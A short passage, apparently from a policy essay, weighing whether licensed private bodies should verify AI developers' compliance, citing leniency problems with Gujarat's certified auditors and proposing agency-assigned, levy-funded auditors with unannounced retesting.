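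Another option in the federal debate is to license private verification organizations. The government would decide what developers must achieve, and licensed bodies would work out how to test for it. The tests could then change faster than a statute can, and the threat of losing a licence should discourage careless work. But Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate, which they could lose for inaccurate reports. If developers can choose among several licensed bodies, those bodies will still compete to be the most lenient. A federal agency could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a levy on developers, and repeating some of their tests without warning.
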